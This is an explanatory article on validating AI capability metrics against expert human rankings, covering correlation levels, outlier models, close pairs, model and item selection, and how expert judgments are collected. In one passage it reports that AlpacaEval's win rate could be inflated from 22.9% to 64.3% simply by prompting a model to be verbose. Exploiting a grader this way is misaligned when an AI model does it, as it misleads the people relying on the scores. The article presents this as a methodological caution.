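# Validating an AI capability metric against expert human rankings: rank correlation, blinding and small samples

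## What it means to check a metric against human rankings

An AI capability metric is an automated procedure that gives each AI model a score meant to reflect some ability, such as translating, summarizing or following instructions. To validate a metric against a human ranking, researchers score a group of models with it, have expert judges rank the same models from best to worst, and measure how closely the two rankings agree. Researchers have justified new metrics this way since the early 2000s, first in machine translation and now for the language models that grade chatbots.

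A team can easily rerun a metric after every change to a model, while expert evaluation is slow. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, put one large manual evaluation of summaries at over 3,000 hours of human effort. But nobody knows at first whether the metric measures the intended ability. If a program counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, for example, someone has to test whether that count rises and falls with quality, usually by comparing the metric's ranking with the experts'. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, compares such a metric to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, as when a trial of an AIDS drug measures viral load instead of how long and how well patients live. Doctors can rely on the surrogate only if earlier studies have shown that it predicts the outcome they care about.

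### Whole models and single items

An item is one task, question or prompt on which a metric or a judge scores a model's output. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) arranges the scores in two matrices, each with one row for each of $N$ models and one column for each of $M$ items. In the first matrix, $x_{ij}$ is the metric's score for model $i$'s output on item $j$, and in the second, $z_{ij}$ is the human score for the same output.

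The model-level correlation comes from averaging each row and correlating the averages:

$$r_{\text{model}} = \operatorname{corr}\left\{(\bar{x}_i, \bar{z}_i)\right\}_{i=1}^{N}, \qquad \bar{x}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} x_{ij}, \quad \bar{z}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} z_{ij}$$

Each model contributes one pair of numbers, so a thousand items on six models still leave six pairs to correlate. (Most of the literature calls models "systems" and this figure "system-level".) The item-level correlation stays with the individual outputs. Deutsch and colleagues correlate the two sets of scores within each column and then average over the columns:

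$$r_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \operatorname{corr}\left\{(x_{ij}, z_{ij})\right\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

Other researchers pool all $N \times M$ outputs and compute a single correlation. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), a paper on evaluating translation metrics, lists both versions as common practice, so readers need to check how the scores behind a published "segment-level" figure were grouped.

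The two levels can give very different results. Here are invented scores for three models on two items, with human scores from 1 to 5 and metric scores from 0 to 100.

| Model | Item 1, humans | Item 1, metric | Item 2, humans | Item 2, metric | Average, humans | Average, metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 60 | 3 | 90 | 4 | 75 |
| Q | 1 | 90 | 5 | 30 | 3 | 60 |
| R | 3 | 30 | 1 | 60 | 2 | 45 |

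The humans rank Q last on item 1 and first on item 2, while the metric ranks it first on item 1 and last on item 2. The correlation within each item is −0.5, so using this metric to pick the best answer to a given prompt would be worse than guessing. Yet both columns of averages give the order P, Q, R, so the model-level correlation is 1.

A metric can also agree with humans about which output is better on every item but rank the models differently on average. Suppose humans and the metric both score model X one point above model Y on nine items, and both score Y higher on the tenth, the humans by one point and the metric by twenty. X then has the higher average from the humans, but Y has the higher average from the metric.

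Gaps of this kind occur in real data. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers drawn from nine models. A human user had already voted on each pair. None of the judges agreed well with the voters on single pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. Han and Kim then turned each judge's verdicts into a ranking of the nine models and compared it with the human ranking using Spearman's rho, a rank correlation that runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. Rho was 0.97 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but 0.22 for GPT-6 Luna.

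Averaging probably explains most of this, because it cancels errors that affect all models alike but not errors that favor particular models. Luna preferred Anthropic's models much more often than the voters did, and adding more items would not correct that. The voters also account for part of the low kappas, since each pair has only one user's vote and even an excellent judge would disagree with a careless vote.

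A high model-level correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) gives an example from search engine evaluation. A baseline that assumed every unjudged document was irrelevant agreed with human labels less than chance would (a coefficient of −0.34), but its ranking of search systems still correlated at 0.70 with the ranking based on human labels.

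Which level matters depends on the use. The model level matters when deciding which model is more capable, and the item level when filtering individual answers. The best metric for one use may not be the best for the other. In the 2025 round of the WMT shared task, a yearly competition among translation metrics, large language models did well at ranking whole systems, but older baselines that compare a translation with a reference beat them on single segments (Lavie et al., 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

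### Six models and two orders

The example from here on is invented. A team builds a metric and tries it on six models, which it codes A to F. Experts rank the six from best (1) to worst (6), and the metric's scores give a second ranking.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Metric's rank | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The metric's ranking looks similar to the experts', except that it swaps A with B and E with F. Because the experts ranked whole models and didn't score individual outputs, the team can compute a correlation across models but not across outputs.

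### From BLEU to automated graders

The practice took its present shape with *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), which offered a translation metric of the same name as an "automated understudy to skilled human judges". The metric counts how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in human reference translations, with a penalty for output that is too short. Papineni and colleagues tested it on Chinese news sentences in five English versions, three by commercial programs and two by people. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers, none of them a professional translator, rated 250 of these translations from 1 to 5. BLEU ranked the five sources in the same order as the judges did, and its scores correlated at 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers'. The correlations were this high partly because both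 human translators had BLEU scores more than twice the best program's, and a gap that wide makes a high correlation easy to get. Papineni and colleagues claimed the match only for averages over many sentences. A fluent "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference has "economy of East Asia", but they expected such accidents to affect all the translations alike and cancel out.

Lin justified ROUGE, a family of word-overlap metrics for summaries, in the same way, with human scores as the ground truth. The results were already uneven. On summaries of single documents from a 2002 evaluation campaign, all 17 variants of ROUGE correlated with the human scores at 0.95 or better. On 100-word summaries of several documents from 2001, the variant that counts single words reached only 0.48 across 14 summarizers. Removing very common words from the texts, a small preprocessing step, raised this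 correlation to 0.86.

Once chatbots made it necessary to grade open-ended answers, comparing answers with a fixed reference no longer worked well. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, proposed using a strong language model as the grader. Their evidence was at the item level: GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, gave model-level evidence for AlpacaEval, a metric in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Its ranking correlated at 0.94 with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, and correcting for answer length raised this to 0.98, over 38 models. Despite the 0.94 correlation, any developer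 could exploit the uncorrected metric with one line of instructions. Dubois and colleagues raised a model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by telling it to be verbose instead of concise.

These correlations have often not held up on other datasets. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews how the developers of the main metrics, from BLEU to AlpacaEval, first validated them. The developers generally reported good correlations, but they used different tasks, datasets and coefficients, and some compared whole models while others compared single outputs, so the figures are little help in deciding which metric is better. Later studies often contradicted each other. For example, single-word ROUGE was the weakest ROUGE variant in one study of news summaries but the best in another study that used a different dataset. Language-model graders tend to do better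 than the older metrics, but Oliva and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which their correlations were still low to moderate and varied a great deal.

Reiter's review of 284 correlations from 34 papers includes a series from the WMT organizers, who computed BLEU's correlation with human rankings of English-to-German news translation every year. The correlation was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. The metric, the language pair and the kind of text were the same, so Reiter suspects that the result depends heavily on the particular systems, the exact texts and how the humans judged the translations. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that the reliability of language-model judges varies with the dataset, the property being judged and the form of the human annotation.

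### What agreement can establish

A high model-level correlation shows only that the metric agreed with these judges about these models on these items. Any wider claim is an extrapolation, and sometimes a poor one. *Auto-Arena* (2024), which proposes a rival metric, compared length-controlled AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena's English-only scores on at most nine models and found a correlation of 0.82, well below the 0.98 on 38 models. Both figures may be correct, since they describe different groups of models.

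The check also assumes that the judges are right. If the experts reward long answers, a metric that only counts words will pass. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena only a "silver standard" for this reason, since internet users may judge by surface features and miss factual errors. Oliva and colleagues cite a comparison over 20 datasets in which language models' ratings correlated better with non-experts' judgments than with experts', so agreement with non-experts is weak evidence of expert-level grading. Experts also disagree among themselves. Human opinion is also a stand-in for usefulness. Reiter found just one paper that compared BLEU scores of whole systems with how well people performed a task using the output, and every correlation in it was below 0.70.

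A metric can also be checked against a model's scores that stand in for human judgment. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, tested 20 models on filling gaps in stories and found that ROUGE and four other standard metrics hardly agreed with quality scores at the model level. The highest Kendall's tau (the share of model pairs ordered alike minus the share ordered differently) was 0.141. But the quality scores came from GPT-4.1-mini, which they had checked against two human annotators on 300 outputs, with average correlations of 0.60 and 0.56. The low tau counts against the five metrics if GPT-4.1-mini's scores reflect the quality of the stories, and the evidence that they do is moderate.

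To run such a check, a team first names the capability and picks models and items on which the metric could plausibly fail. It has experts rank the models without knowing which is which, and it fixes the metric's settings before anyone compares the two rankings. Then it computes the agreement between them, works out how likely agreement that strong would be by chance with so few models, and estimates how far noise in the scores or the judgments may have shifted it. If the team tried several metrics and kept the best, it needs new models or new judgments to test that metric.

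## Choosing the models and the tasks

The choice of models can largely determine a validation's result before anyone collects a judgment. Suppose there are six models: A and B are strong, C and D are middling, and E and F are weak, with wide gaps between the groups. Twelve of the 15 possible pairs then contain models from different groups, and almost any metric with some connection to quality will order those correctly. The team's metric gets all twelve right but orders only one of the three close pairs correctly, C and D. Even a metric that reversed all three close pairs would have a Spearman's rho of 0.83.

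If all six models were nearly equal in capability, every pair would be hard to order, and a metric that agreed with the experts on 13 of the 15 pairs would be impressive. The same agreement would be less impressive if the models were far apart. Ranks don't show the size of the gaps between models, so a reader who sees only the rank correlation can't tell how hard the test was.

### Outlier models

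An outlier here is a model much better or much worse than all the others. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, measured how much outliers matter, using translation systems from the 2019 round of WMT. The organizers had judged metrics by Pearson's r, the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on scores instead of ranks, and a single extreme point can change r drastically. Most language pairs had only 10 to 15 systems. Mathur and colleagues computed r for each metric with and without the outliers, and these are some of the results:

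| Languages | Systems, all / without outliers | Metric | r, all | r, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 / 20 | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–German | 22 / 20 | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | 22 / 20 | ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 / 9 | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 / 10 | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| English–Russian | 12 / 11 | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |

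YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source text and needs no reference translation, is the most striking case. Its correlation of 0.92 for English–German came from giving low scores to the two outliers, which were very bad systems. Among the other 20 systems, its scores had no relation to the human ones. BLEU also looks almost as good as ESIM, a trained neural metric, when the outliers are included, but it is worse without them.

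An outlier can also lower a correlation. In the English–Russian data, YiSi-2 gave a poor system a very high score, and in the Gujarati–English data most metrics made a similar error. Dropping the outlier raises BLEU's correlation for Gujarati–English to 0.97, but it also hides a real scoring error. A validation should therefore report the correlation with and without the outlier.

Mathur and colleagues propose a rule for spotting outliers from the human scores $s_i$:

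$$\text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \operatorname{median}\left|s_i - \operatorname{median}(s)\right|, \qquad z_i = \frac{s_i - \operatorname{median}(s)}{\text{MAD}}$$

They discard a system if $z_i$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5. Suppose that experts scored six models at 82, 80, 79, 77, 76 and 41. The median is 78, the median distance from it is 2, and the MAD is about 3. The last model has a $z$ of about −12.5, so it's an outlier. The more common method, which uses the mean and standard deviation, would give it a $z$ of only about −2 and miss it, because the outlier lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation. The rule uses only human scores because a system that looks odd only when the two sets of scores are compared may be one that the metric got wrong, and a validation should find such errors.

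A terrible model affects rank correlations less, since it can't rank more than one place below the next worst, but easy pairs still raise them. If the team added two hopeless models to its six, and both the experts and the metric put them last in the same order, the metric would go from 13 correct pairs out of 15 to 26 out of 28 without being any better. A team that collects only ranks can't apply the rule above, so it should also ask the experts for some indication of the gaps between models.

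### Close pairs

People usually need a metric to compare models of similar quality, such as this month's version and last month's, or two leading models. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent summarization papers and found that the average reported improvement on the usual collection of news articles was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, the single-word variant. They then tested how well metrics agree with humans when the gap between models is that small.

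Deutsch and colleagues used data from two earlier studies in which people had judged 100 summaries from each summarizer. SummEval had 16 summarizers, which form 120 pairs, and REALSumm had 25, which form 300. The researchers sorted the pairs by the gap between the two summarizers' metric scores and computed Kendall's tau on the closest 10% of pairs, then the closest 20%, and so on up to all of them.

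Over all pairs, ROUGE-1 had a tau of 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm. For pairs less than 0.5 points apart, tau was 0.08 and 0.0, which is close to chance. BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare the meanings of words, dropped from 0.77 over all SummEval pairs to 0.42 on the closest fifth. QAEval, which generates questions from a reference summary and checks how many the new summary answers, also did much worse on close pairs. So most of ROUGE's overall correlation came from pairs that were easy to order.

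The near-zero correlations are uncertain partly because they rest on few pairs. On SummEval, only about a fifth of the 120 pairs scored within 0.5 points of each other, and a tau of 0.08 on 24 pairs means that ROUGE ordered roughly 13 correctly and 11 incorrectly. Deutsch and colleagues also acknowledge that the human judgments were too noisy to separate similar summarizers reliably, so the judges may have been wrong in some of the cases counted as ROUGE's errors. These results give little reason to trust ROUGE when the gap is small, though they don't prove that it is useless there.

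The translation data support the same conclusion. Mathur and colleagues compared BLEU with human judgments on 1,362 pairs of systems. When two systems' BLEU scores differed by a statistically significant gap of less than 3 points, humans found no significant difference in more than half the cases. Most papers at the time reported gains in this range, of 1 or 2 points. Even for gaps of 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality.

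A metric's correlation with human judgments is unstable when it is computed on a few models of similar quality, whether they are good or bad. In 2019, the WMT organizers found that for seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as they narrowed the comparison to the top systems, and it approached zero or went negative for the top four. Mathur and colleagues then moved a window of four systems along the whole ranking, from worst to best, and found large swings at every level of quality. For German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human judgments on the systems ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 on the top four, although the two groups share three systems. A team that validates a metric on four frontier models should expect similar swings.

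Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, found the same sensitivity in language models. Their study, often called BenchBench after the software they released with it, covers results up to January 2024 and mostly compares one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) with another. One comparison used human judgments. It set Chatbot Arena's ranking, which comes from user votes, against the ranking from MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 grades the answers. Kendall's tau between the two ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the subset of models. Across benchmarks, agreement was lower for models next to each other in the ranking than for models drawn at random, and the difference was larger for small subsets.

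Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models drawn at random from the full range, which cut the variation in their results by about a third. They also recommend reporting separate figures for groups of 5, 10 or 20 neighboring models. Without those figures, the random draw only gives a more stable estimate of how well the metric ranks models across the full range, which is easier than ranking neighboring models.

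That study, which appeared again at NeurIPS 2025 as *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, used models that are long out of date, but the pattern has lasted. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) examined small benchmarks cut from larger ones, using results for several hundred models. It found that the small and full versions agree more often on which of two models is better when the models are further apart in performance. It therefore rates a small benchmark by how far apart two models must be for the versions to agree at a set rate, normally 80%. A validation against experts could be reported in the same way, for example as "agrees with the experts on four pairs in five once the scores differ by 6 points", which is more useful to someone comparing two models than a single correlation.

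### Models that are better at everything

A wide range of models causes a further problem, because newer models tend to be better than older ones at nearly everything. For example, a metric might test only arithmetic while experts rank the models by their poetry. If the models run from 2022 to 2026, the newest will probably come first in both rankings. The correlation will be high and real, but the metric will have measured only how advanced each model is in general. Among models of the same generation, the metric might be worthless for judging poetry.

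Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has measured how strong this effect is. It computed Spearman's rho between pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common, and the median was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two on mathematics, and almost as high, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories. As a rough yardstick, a new metric with a rho of 0.7 against an expert ranking predicts that ranking about as well as a coding benchmark might predict the results of a mathematics benchmark.

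The range of release dates affects these figures, as Epoch AI points out. METR's Time Horizons benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. Release dates also predict human preferences. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* uses a model's release date to predict its rating from Chatbot Arena votes, then uses that rating to predict its benchmark scores. Ranking models by release date would therefore also correlate with a human ranking, and a metric ought to beat that trivial baseline.

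A narrower range of dates helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks for the same ability rank models more alike than benchmarks for different abilities. Often they didn't for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, though summarization was an exception. Desai and colleagues then split the models at October 2024, and the findings held in both groups. Models of the same age still differ greatly in size and general strength, and the open models in this study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters.

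The study also found benchmarks that seem to measure the wrong thing. For example, accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. This is probably because many of its questions can be answered correctly by noticing that the text doesn't contain enough information. Someone validating BBQ only against other tests could easily have missed this if they found a high correlation with one of them.

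The remedy in both cases is to check the metric against something it is *not* supposed to measure. If a metric of legal reasoning agrees with a ranking of general ability as well as it agrees with the lawyers' ranking, the validation hasn't shown that it measures legal reasoning. Desai and colleagues also suggest estimating the general factor statistically, as the single combination of benchmark scores that explains most of the differences between models, then removing it and correlating what remains. This requires many models and benchmarks, so a team with six models can't do it convincingly. Such a team can still look for models that are about equally strong overall but differ in the ability in question.

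A few such models can distinguish between two measures that look interchangeable over a long stretch of progress. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed a case involving pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that improvements in loss have gone along with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. The figures below are Kaplan's, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, and compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

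| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has clearly the best loss of the four, yet o1 and o3 both have higher index scores. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, with index scores of 130, 133 and 140. The two measures differ because loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this later stage of training teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

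This example compares two metrics without a human ranking, so it can't show which of them experts would agree with. OpenAI also measured its losses on text from its own codebase, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and losses from different developers aren't comparable. But the example does show that a validation needs models like o3 and GPT-4.5, which reveal that loss and capability differ. A set running from GPT-3.5 to the latest release would have made loss look like a good measure of capability.

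### Which models to include

Most of the models should usually be about as close in ability as those that people will later use the metric to compare. One or two much weaker models are a useful check, since a metric that can't place them correctly is probably broken, but they shouldn't count toward the headline correlation. A wide spread in ability is right if the metric only needs to make coarse distinctions, such as screening out weak models before a more expensive test.

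Models from several developers make a better test than models from one family. Models within a family often differ mainly in size, so any measure that grows with size will match the experts' order. Perlitz and colleagues mention a new benchmark whose developers validated it on six models in only three sizes, and parameter count alone might have done well on those. Testing a single family also can't reveal favoritism between developers. Han and Kim found that GPT-6 Luna was biased toward Anthropic's models, which a comparison of Anthropic's models alone would not have shown.

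Different kinds of model matter for the same reason. BLEU's correlations with human judgment at WMT were low in most years from 2006 to 2012, and Mathur and colleagues suspect that rule-based translation programs were partly responsible. Human judges rated these programs highly, but BLEU tended to give them low scores, and few were left in the competition by 2016. A metric can therefore look better just because the models it misranks have disappeared, and look worse again when a new kind arrives. A team that will use its metric only on its own models has good reason to validate it on those, but then it shouldn't recommend the metric to anyone else.

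Adding a near-copy of a model already in the set makes the sample look larger but provides almost no new evidence. Suppose the team adds a seventh model that is a lightly updated version of B. This creates six new pairs. Five of them repeat comparisons that B already provides, and the order of the sixth, B against its copy, is close to chance.

One way to find near-copies is to compare which items each model gets right. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) selected 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but the method is better than comparing total scores. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found that models with similar accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks still disagreed on 16% to 66% of the items, and top models on 16% to 38%. Two models with equal scores may therefore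 be quite different, and such a pair is well worth including.

If the metric's main use is to compare successive versions of one model, the set should include those versions, and the analysis should treat them as related. Desai and colleagues did this by resampling whole model families when they estimated uncertainty, so that ten versions of one model were not counted as ten independent models.

The team should write down its selection, with exact versions and settings, before it sees any metric scores. Otherwise, it could too easily find a reason to leave out a model that the metric misranked.

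### Which items to use

The items should resemble the work the metric is meant to measure, because the same models can rank differently on a different mix of items. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted benchmark questions by subject and found that 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. The typical model's best and worst ranks across subjects were five places apart. If a team wants to measure how well models help with chemistry, an expert ranking based on general-knowledge answers will be the wrong standard, even if the experts are careful.

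The team must define the capability before it can choose suitable items. According to The Decoder, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks found that 78% defined what they measure, but almost half of those definitions were vague or disputed. If the definition is vague, the experts may rank models by one idea of "reasoning" while the metric measures another, and the team won't know whether a low correlation is due to a flaw in the metric.

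The items must also separate the models. If every model answers nearly everything correctly, small chance differences decide the order, and neither ranking is very informative. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks because the gap between the best model and the median one was under 5% on a normalized scale.

The experts and the metric should evaluate the same outputs, generated once with the same prompts and settings. When Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study, the average correlation was 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others. The questions were the same, but HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not, which probably changed the format of the answers and so whether the scoring program accepted them. The two studies had only three models in common, so the exact figures mean little.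 But if the experts read answers from one setup and the metric scores answers from another, a difference in formatting can look like a disagreement about quality.

One sensible exception is to run the metric on the whole of a large test set, even though experts can usually judge only a small part of it. In the news summarization data that Deutsch and colleagues used, people had judged 100 summaries per summarizer, but the full test set has 11,490 articles. They recommend using the full set for the metric because researchers publish and compare those scores, and because it makes the estimated correlation more precise.

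This works if the judged items are a random sample of the full set. If the experts saw only the short items, or only the ones in their own specialty, the team should compute the metric on those same items. Otherwise the shift in subject alone could reorder the models, as it did between science and art. Even when the sample is random, it's worth keeping the metric's scores on the judged outputs, because any item-level correlation requires matching items. The team can then check whether the metric ranks the models differently on the judged items than on the full set. A large difference would suggest that the judged items are too few or unrepresentative.

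## Collecting the expert ranking

Once the team has chosen the models and items, it needs judges whose ranking it would trust over the metric's. Only a chemist can judge whether a synthesis would work, but patients may be the best judges of whether a patient leaflet is clear.

### Who counts as an expert

Different judges can reach opposite verdicts on the same outputs, so a metric that matches one group's ranking may contradict another's. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 graduates of top US writing programs and 516 college-educated general readers compare pairs of literary excerpts blind. In each pair, a trained writer wrote one excerpt and an AI model wrote the other, both imitating the same well-known author. The odds ratios imply that the writing graduates preferred the AI excerpt for writing quality about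 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%.

Seniority may matter too. In *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), a test of answers to climate questions, a panel of mostly PhD students and postdocs ranked GPT-5 last of five sources, while six senior academics ranked it second. The younger panel had worked with Gemini's output in earlier phases of the project, and Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the panel had grown used to Gemini's style. But the senior group judged only 72 pairs, all picked from cases where the panel and the automated grader disagreed, and its members were co-authors of the study. Their scores also have wide, overlapping confidence intervals. The safer lesson is that people who helped build a dataset with one of the models shouldn't judge that model.

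In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested how closely an expert's specialty has to match the question. Their metric, ScholarQA-CS2, uses a language model to grade long research reports written by AI systems. Four "near-experts" each judged reports on five existing questions in or close to their field. Then five "deep experts", including the same four, each wrote five questions on a topic they knew intimately and judged reports answering them. The metric agreed with the near-experts' overall preference on 65.0% of pairs and with the deep experts' on 57.3%.

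Hwang and colleagues conclude that a language model can stand in for a general researcher but not yet for a specialist. They may be right, but these figures support the conclusion only weakly. The difference between 39 of 60 pairs and 43 of 75 could easily be due to chance, and the second round also replaced one of the AI systems. In a follow-up that gave clearer evidence, experts reviewed passages where their relevance judgments had differed from the metric's result, and the near-experts switched to that result significantly more often. Judges should therefore never see the metric's result before giving their own judgment, especially when they are working at the edge of their specialty.

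For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI required experts to have at least four years' experience (the average was 14) and to go through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) required raters to match experts' scores on at least 80% of practice items before they started. A practice test like this screens out people who misread the instructions, but also people who disagree with whoever set it, so the remaining judges will agree with each other more than experts in general would.

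### What to ask them

If a metric is meant to measure one property, the experts should judge that property. Asking which output they prefer overall is simpler, but they may be weighing something else. ScholarQA-CS2 averages four scores: relevance (the share of paragraphs that address the question), recall (how much of the expected content the report covers), citation precision (the share of citations that support their claims) and citation recall (the share of claims that the citations fully support). Hwang and colleagues compared each score with the experts' overall preference and with their rating of the same property. The table gives the share of pairs on which the metric and the experts agreed.

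| Metric's score | Near-experts, overall preference | Near-experts, same property | Deep experts, overall preference | Deep experts, same property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

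Each pair could end in a win for either report or a tie, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The recall score looks worse than guessing when compared with the experts' overall preferences, but moderately good when compared with their ratings of recall. Citation precision didn't improve with the narrower comparison, probably because the experts had picked their own claims to check and these often differed from the metric's. When 15 other researchers checked the same claims as the metric, they agreed with it 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim.

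The average of the four scores hardly changed, so a team validating an overall quality score can ask experts for an overall preference. This is also faster, since ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, compared with 90 minutes when experts also rated the properties.

### Scores, whole-model rankings and pairwise choices

In the first format, the expert reads one output at a time and scores it, often from 1 to 5, and the team averages the scores for each model. The workload grows with the number of outputs, so six models on 50 items require 300 ratings from each expert. The usual problem is that experts use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists rated Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. One expert's average was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81% across experts.

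A harsh judge does little harm if every judge scores every model, because all the models lose points alike. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 professionals graded six models' answers to business problems, and the ten harshest and ten most lenient graders put the models in almost the same order. But if a harsh judge grades only some of the models, those models will look worse than they are. Single outputs often tie on a five-point scale, but averages over many items seldom do. Scores also show the size of the gaps between models, which the team needs to spot outliers, and they allow an item-level correlation.

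The second format asks experts to use each model in their own work for days or weeks and then rank the models. This can reveal qualities that a single answer can't, such as whether a model is reliable from day to day. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical users, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

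The weakness of this format is that each expert runs a different test. Itzhak and colleagues had language models judge answers to coding problems from the viewpoint of several invented users. In a match between GPT-5.1 and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the simulated beginner and the simulated advanced programmer preferred opposite models, each by more than nine to one, on the same prompts. Real users may differ less, but a team should at least give its experts a common list of tasks. It should also allow ties, so that experts don't have to invent an order for models they can't tell apart. Giving each of six models a week takes six weeks per expert and yields only one ranking from each, with no item-level data. As a less time-consuming compromise, *Copilot Arena* (2025) collected 11,604 votes on code suggestions from 1,642 developers while they worked.

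In the third format, the expert sees two outputs for the same item and picks the better one, which avoids the problem of differing scales. Zhao and colleagues had the same 15 experts also compare the paintings in pairs, and agreement among them rose from 0.697 to 0.795 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. But the comparisons took about 108 hours, while the ratings took 7. One expert's comparisons, about seven hours of work, correlated at 0.86 with the full panel's ranking from comparisons. Three experts' ratings, about an hour and a half of work in total, correlated at 0.91 with the panel's ranking from ratings. The 0.91 is somewhat inflated because those three experts made up most of the five-person panel. Even so, a team with few expert hours may do better with ratings from several people.

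Having experts compare outputs, rather than judge them one at a time, can also improve agreement only slightly. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge the same translations in several ways and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the two language pairs tested, alpha was 0.22 and 0.23 when translators marked errors in one translation at a time, 0.24 for both pairs when they only chose between two translations, and 0.25 and 0.36 when they marked errors in two translations side by side. Choosing between two translations cost about a third less than marking errors but missed subtle differences.

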